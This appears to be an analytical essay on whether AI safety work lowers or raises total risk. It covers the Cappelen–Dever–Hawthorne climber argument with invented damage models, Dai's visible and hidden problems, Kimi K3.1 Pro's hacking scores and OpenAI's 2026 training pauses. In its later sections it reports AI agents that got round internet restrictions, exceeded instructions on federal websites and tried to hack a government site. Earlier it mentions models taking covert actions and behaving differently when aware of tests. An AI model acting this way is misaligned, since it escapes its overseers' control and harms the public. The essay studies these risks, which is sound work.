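*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how dependence changes an estimate of catastrophe. Grossi starts from a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which humanity survives if any of four things happens: extremely powerful AI proves impossible, people ban research into it, its goals turn out to be safe, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of happening when the previous ones have not, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

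But people would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI has safe goals. If half of the chance of successful oversight depends on this, oversight has only a 25% chance of succeeding when the goals are unsafe. The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%, which is 1.5 times the earlier figure. If a third of the chance of successful oversight depends on safe goals and another third on a successful ban, the chance of disaster rises to 10.4%. The 50% figures reflect ignorance of the true probabilities, so none of these results is a forecast.

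A person and an AI system may make less similar mistakes than two AI systems do. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses this point to criticise a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because none identified more than 70% of hazards. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and the AI system independently notices 70%, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). Radpour also cites a medical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

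The 6% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If the AI system missed half the hazards that the researcher missed, 10% would escape both, and if it missed all of them, it would add nothing. A researcher who stopped looking and relied on the system would miss 30% instead of 20%. Radpour recognises this danger and recommends that testers measure how much the errors overlap and how people respond to the system's advice.

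### A repair to a stronger model

Even a real repair may not make a new model safer than the old one. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the following month it published the model's weights, the numerical settings that let anyone run and modify it. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

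| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removals lowered the new model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the roughly 57 points that the rest of its training had added. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. AISI also found it a capable attacker. In tests on three simulated networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

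The 90.5% figure shows what the removals achieved, and the 33.3% figure shows how the danger changed from one release to the next. Neither shows how much the release added to total risk, because attackers had other models to choose from. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Removing material from training still has an advantage for open models, because users can strip out trained refusals of dangerous requests, but to restore missing knowledge they would have to find the material and train the model on it.

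### What a convincing before-and-after test needs

The final tests should include situations that the developers did not use while designing the patch. These should cover agentic tasks as well as chat, and some should resemble the material from which the model learned to misbehave. As the fishing trip example shows, outsiders are unlikely to guess which details matter, so evaluators would need access to the training data or a good description of it.

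A patched model has had more training than the original, and any extra training can change its behaviour. To isolate the patch's effect, evaluators could compare the patched model with a copy that received the same amount of unrelated training, and repeat both training runs several times. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, runs with the same training produced scores from 0.25 to 0.36, so a single pair of runs could have shown a 30% improvement by chance.

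To deal with test awareness, evaluators could rebuild real tasks from records of ordinary use, with the users' permission, and check whether the model can tell them from the originals. They could also repeat the experiment that edited the model's reasoning, before and after the patch. If covert actions fell by a similar proportion whether or not the model thought it was being tested, test awareness would be a poor explanation for the fall.

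As with other software, testers need about 30,000 representative tasks without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. They should record how serious each failure is as well as how many there are, and watch for increases in failures that the patch did not target. The developer would have to keep counting failures after release, because users will bring tasks that the testers did not anticipate.

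Evaluators would also have to repeat the tests after every later round of training. Jose and Stastny's model passed its tests, but the next round of training made it more misaligned than the unpatched models.

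## The argument that AI safety work can raise the total danger

Developers struggle to show that a repair to an AI model has worked. In *AI safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that even a repair that works as intended could make the world more dangerous. They claim that, under certain assumptions, safety measures delay the first disaster until AI systems are powerful enough to make it worse. In the formula for total risk, the failure rate would fall but severity would rise by more.

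Their preprint, *AI Safety* (2024), sets out the argument in full. The abstract of their article in *Philosophical Studies* gives the same assumptions and replies.

### The climber and the chalk

Suppose you are certain that a rock climber will fall. Four feet above the ground, the climber asks you for chalk, which improves grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, but it will help the climber get higher first, so a fall that would have broken a few bones may instead be fatal. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that you should not hand over the chalk. Their argument about AI has the same shape:

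1. **Certain failure:** A safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting worse:** The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the outcome to be.
3. **Comparison:** You should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
4. **Common decency:** If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

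For its second and third premises, the argument requires only that later failures are worse on average. Other factors could soften or worsen a particular failure. For example, a more powerful AI might help people build better safeguards.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, although they think other definitions would work. If an AI system breaks into a company's computers and kills nobody, the break-in is not a failure by this definition, so preventing it does not in itself postpone the first failure.

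The argument applies to AI safety work only where that work helps developers build or release more powerful systems. Some safety measures have no comparable effect. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't make burglars stronger. But climbing chalk also helps climbers go higher, much as antilock brakes may encourage drivers to go faster.

### Optimism, mitigation and holism

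Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three classes. Optimists deny that failure is certain. But it isn't enough for them to expect far fewer disasters, because fewer disasters mean a longer wait for the next one, which will then be worse. They have to show that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

- **Bottlenecking:** Every safeguard depends on people, rules, computer code or switches that can fail, which limits how reliable it can be.
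- **The perfection barrier:** Causing damage takes only power, while preventing all of it takes very fine control. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.
- **Equilibrium fluctuation:** Even if AI improves safeguards as fast as it increases the danger, the balance will vary, and a short period in which the danger is ahead could be enough for a catastrophe.

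The first two reasons are weaker than they look. Defence in depth can make up for fallible safeguards, and airliners became far safer despite fallible people and parts. That doesn't show AI developers can do the same, because their safeguards may share weaknesses, and an AI failure might kill millions of people, which no airliner could.

Mitigators accept that a failure will come but want to limit its harm. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation has bottlenecks too, and that undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. Mitigation may also delay failures, which makes them worse. Even if the average date stays the same, mitigation may spread the possible dates further apart, which raises the average damage if damage grows at an increasing rate the later a failure happens.

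For example, suppose the damage a failure would cause starts at 1 and grows by about 10% a year. A failure in year 10 causes damage of 2.7. If the failure is instead equally likely to happen now or in year 20, the average date is still year 10, but the average damage is 4.2.

They concede that some measures both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher, but the climber could also grab them while falling. Handles could therefore be a good idea even though they lead to a fall from higher up.

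Holists say that comparing first failures is a mistake because everything that happens matters. Some think a worse first failure would teach people more. Others think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider that claim too speculative to rely on.

A third kind of holist assumes that a catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does. In an example from the preprint, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village.

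They doubt that AI resembles this example, because the later events are less certain. The destruction of the village might lead people to protect the town. With the example's numbers, letting the village be destroyed would save lives on balance if doing so cut the town's chance of destruction by more than about seven percentage points. Safety measures might also bring the final catastrophe closer, since AI that seems safe attracts more money for building stronger AI.

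### A model of the first failure

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Failures arrive at random at a rate of h a year. A failure today does damage of 1, and a failure after t years does damage of exp(0.1t), which reaches 7.4 in year 20. The danger then ends, perhaps because people have learned to build AI that cannot fail in this way. The expected damage from the first failure is

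h / (0.1 − h) × (exp((0.1 − h) × 20) − 1)

When h is exactly 0.1, this formula breaks down and the answer is 20h, or 2.

| Failures a year (h) | Chance of a failure within 20 years | Average damage if one happens | Expected damage from the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.97% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 63% | 2.72 | 1.72 |
| 0.02 | 33% | 3.00 | 0.99 |

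Halving the rate from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the expected damage by 30%, because a failure is still almost certain and comes later on average. A twentyfold cut lowers the expected damage by about a quarter, because there is then a two in three chance that no failure happens before the danger ends. Safety engineers would have to cut the rate about thirteenfold to bring the expected damage back to its original level.

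If this model were accurate, a modest safety programme would be worse than none, and a very good one would be better than either. Judging the programme by its early results would also be misleading, because the first reductions would do harm even if they were steps towards a rate low enough to help.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows:

| Assumption changed | Expected damage at h = 0.4 | At h = 0.2 | At h = 0.02 |
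|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.73 | 0.99 |
| The danger ends after 5 years | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| The danger never ends | 1.33 | 2.00 | No limit |
| Damage grows three times as fast | 3.46 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| Every failure counts, not just the first | 25.6 | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| Safety measures also halve the growth of damage | 1.33 (no measures) | 1.27 | 0.55 |

**Failure may not be certain.** If the danger lasts forever at a constant rate, a failure will eventually happen, and every reduction in the rate makes the first failure worse on average. If the danger ends after five years, even the first halving of the rate helps. Failure can also be avoidable without an end date if the rate keeps falling. For example, if the rate starts at 2% a year and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is about 18%. The expected damage is still unlimited unless the rate falls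 faster than the damage grows, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt people can achieve that.

Cappelen and colleagues answer the learning argument by saying that if safety measures make one climb end worse, they make every climb end worse. This assumes that one climb doesn't affect the next, but investigating an airliner crash often makes another less likely. AI developers can also learn from incidents that kill nobody, and so lower the failure rate before anything happens that counts as a failure. Learning can also count against safety measures, if they prevent the small failures from which developers would have learned the most. Recording close calls, as airlines do, preserves much of that learning.

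The original version of the model leaves out all harm after the first failure. That makes sense only if the first failure ends the danger, either by destroying humanity or by frightening people into stopping. If AI systems keep failing at the same rate, h, for the full 20 years, the total expected damage is proportional to h. Halving the rate then halves the damage, and the cumulativeness thesis holds exactly.

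**Some safety measures slow or stop development.** A reader on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, objected that the chalk in the climbing analogy very poorly represents a pause or halt, the central safety measure some people argue for. In the model, halving both the failure rate and the growth of damage lowers the expected damage slightly, from 1.33 to 1.27, while preventing the climb altogether lowers it to zero.

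The third row from the bottom supports Cappelen and colleagues' argument. When damage grows three times as fast, cutting the rate twentyfold still makes the expected damage more than five times as large, and only a cut of about 150-fold keeps it from rising. Anyone who believes that AI will become vastly more dangerous within a few years, and that only the first disaster matters, has to take their argument seriously.

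### Visible and hidden problems

Safety work could also do harm even if it never delays a failure. In November 2025 the computer engineer Wei Dai published *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which divides AI safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can see them. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but they may well release one that has problems they don't understand. Dai concludes that solving the visible problems brings forward the release of very powerful AI and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.

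Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it has solved every visible problem. In this invented example, the visible problems take ten years to solve and a hidden one takes 12, so people live with the hidden danger for two years. If extra research solves the visible problems in seven years, people live with the hidden danger for five. If researchers instead make the hidden problem visible, the company waits until year 12 and people are never exposed to it. This is why Dai considers making a hidden problem visible almost as good as solving it.

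An AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons is a visible problem because a company's leaders can easily see why they should not release it. Dai at first gave no examples of hidden problems, reasoning that most readers would dismiss any real one. A follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, lists several. For example, AI systems may cooperate so well that wealth and power become concentrated, or they may be bad at philosophy, which could lead people who rely on them into catastrophic mistakes.

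Several readers doubted that visible problems stop anyone from deploying AI systems. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had produced a stream of Nazi remarks. Another argued that Anthropic would not delay a model's release over flaws in the document describing its intended behaviour, so improving that document would make the model safer without speeding up its release. In the example above, if the company will release its system after five years whatever happens, solving the visible problems by then only reduces the danger.

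Dai replied that the argument still applies to the problems that do hold up a release. This defence is fair, but it makes the claim much narrower. To apply it, someone has to know which problems those are, and an outsider may learn this only when a company stops work because of one.

A different objection is that researchers may need to work on visible problems in today's models first to learn how to control later ones. Dai attributes a version of this objection to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who defended training models on human ratings partly as preparation for harder problems. One reader added that the most useful time to work on a danger may be just after it becomes visible, when people can test solutions on real systems. Another reader, however, worried that work on visible faults often makes hidden ones worse, and gave training on human ratings as the main example.

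If work on visible problems does hasten release, its value depends on how much of the danger is hidden. Suppose the work removes problems that make up 80% of the total danger and brings release forward by a year. People are then exposed to the remaining 20% a year sooner, which is probably a good trade. If the visible problems make up only 5% of the danger, it is probably a bad one. Nobody can measure these shares, for the same reason nobody can measure unlisted risk.

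### Accidents as warnings

The claim that only the first failure matters is more plausible if that failure leads to a ban. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that accidents could bring about a worldwide research ban by convincing people of the danger and giving rival countries a point on which to agree. Such a ban is one of the four routes to survival in their model, which Grossi adapted.

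They use a story to illustrate how preventing an accident could lead to a worse one. A safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody intervenes, and AI companies go on to build a system that defeats the safety technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing an accident avoids the direct harm and may barely change the chance of a ban. They want more work on "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use an accident, once it has occurred, to build support for a ban. They think an accident is more likely to produce that support if it is large, an AI system clearly caused it, and developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system.

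The illustrative model can show how likely a ban would have to be. Suppose all failures count, but each has some chance of producing a ban that ends the danger for good:

| Chance that a failure leads to a lasting ban | Expected damage at h = 0.4 | At h = 0.2 | At h = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.6 | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 15.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

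Halving the failure rate does harm only if the chance that a disaster leads to a ban is above about 35%. Cutting the rate twentyfold helps in every row of the table. The argument for valuing accidents as warnings therefore holds only if disasters lead to bans fairly often and safety work can't do much better than halve the failure rate.

The historical evidence for this is mixed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite the Hindenburg disaster, which they say ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island accident. They write that nobody has since built an American nuclear plant from scratch, although a utility has added two reactors to an existing plant in Georgia. They also acknowledge that nobody has banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year. No ban prompted by an accident has lasted close to the thousands of years they have in mind.

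Their story has a weakness, which they partly recognise when they write that a narrow escape might persuade people as well as an accident could. If the safety technology stopped an AI system from destroying a city and everybody heard about it, the world would get the warning without losing the city. Prevention removes the warning only if people never learn how close the disaster came or don't believe it.

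Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, accept that preventing accidents might backfire but reject letting them happen in the hope of a ban. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. Companies could describe a small accident as a glitch they can fix, while a very large one might come too late. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. People who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility when they used it to argue for a ban.

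Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger over jobs lost to AI to build support for a ban. They accept the awkward consequence that it may be better in the short run to let automation happen quickly, because gradual job losses would not unite workers. They admit that mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI.

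In a published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that accident leveraging means working hard for a ban after an accident has happened, not causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They also doubt that unemployment would be more effective. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in 19th-century England, and unhappy American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. AI also becomes harder to remove as businesses use it more widely.

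The response is convincing on the ethical point but does not settle how to divide resources. People who prepare for accidents instead of preventing them still make accidents somewhat more likely, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have not shown that extremely powerful AI would end up in a destructive conflict with humanity, since countries also have conflicting goals and mostly do not destroy each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never claimed certainty, only a substantial chance that attempts to give AI safe goals will fail. This doesn't contradict the first premise of the climber argument, which concerns 10,000 deaths, a much smaller event than human extinction. But anyone unsure that the worst will happen has reason to think that a large enough reduction in risk could avoid it.

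### OpenAI's pauses and reviews in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most advanced models, which provides a small test of these arguments. The first pause followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason: early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

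OpenAI also began to monitor its models more closely during training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under the new rules, an automated system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the training run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI moved safety research into secured computing environments first, while many other projects waited.

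The new safeguards did not prevent another breach. In September an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and the company reported that an assumption in its safety case had failed (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October in environments without internet access, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

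None of these incidents was a failure in the sense of the climber argument, because nobody died, so they provide little evidence about whether such a failure is certain. The failed assumption is still a good example of bottlenecking. The incidents fit the second premise better, since OpenAI itself says that the risks of developing and testing models grow as they become more capable.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. The two pauses halted part of the development of stronger models, but only briefly. In the illustrative model, damage grows by about 0.7% over their combined 25 days, so the delay itself achieved almost nothing. The value of the pauses therefore depends on the safeguards that OpenAI added. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The safeguards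 were thus also the condition for building stronger models, much as chalk lets a climber go higher.

But this does not show that OpenAI would have stopped permanently without them. The company might have resumed anyway, or a competitor might have overtaken it. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. If the same models would otherwise be developed with worse containment, the comparison with chalk fails, because the climber would go just as high without it.

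The new monitoring also slows development a little, because it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If that made damage grow a sixth more slowly in the model, halving the failure rate would raise expected damage from 1.33 to 1.55 instead of 1.73. This conversion is crude, since a company can buy more computers, but it suggests that a modest added cost would not slow development enough to prevent the rise in expected damage.

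Required reviews could matter more than the pauses or the monitoring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applied its risk assessments to models released outside the company, and only in some cases to models used inside it. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If reviewers can refuse permission and sometimes do, making a model safer does not automatically lead to a stronger one. But the reviews may mainly reassure customers and investors if they always end in approval. Outsiders could begin to tell which is happening if OpenAI published how often reviews had stopped or delayed a model, and for how long.

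The pauses support part of Dai's argument. Weak containment was a visible problem that stopped work at a leading company until the company believed it had dealt with it. By Dai's reasoning, containment research is more likely to hasten powerful AI than research on problems that have never stopped anyone. But better containment, like Hansson's sprinklers, may also help with dangers nobody has identified. Dai's objection is weaker against such protections than against repairs to one visible fault.

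The incidents had some effect as warnings. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, and that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers. But Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect three features to lead to a ban, and these incidents had only one of them. AI systems had clearly caused the incidents, but the harm was small and OpenAI had a specific flaw to fix. The incidents fit Sterri and Skjelbred's prediction that companies will treat small accidents as repairable glitches.

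OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites, and Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education site. The public learned of these incidents even though safeguards or luck had kept the harm small. Requiring companies to publish such close calls would give the public more warning than weakening safeguards would, and would not depend on anyone being hurt.
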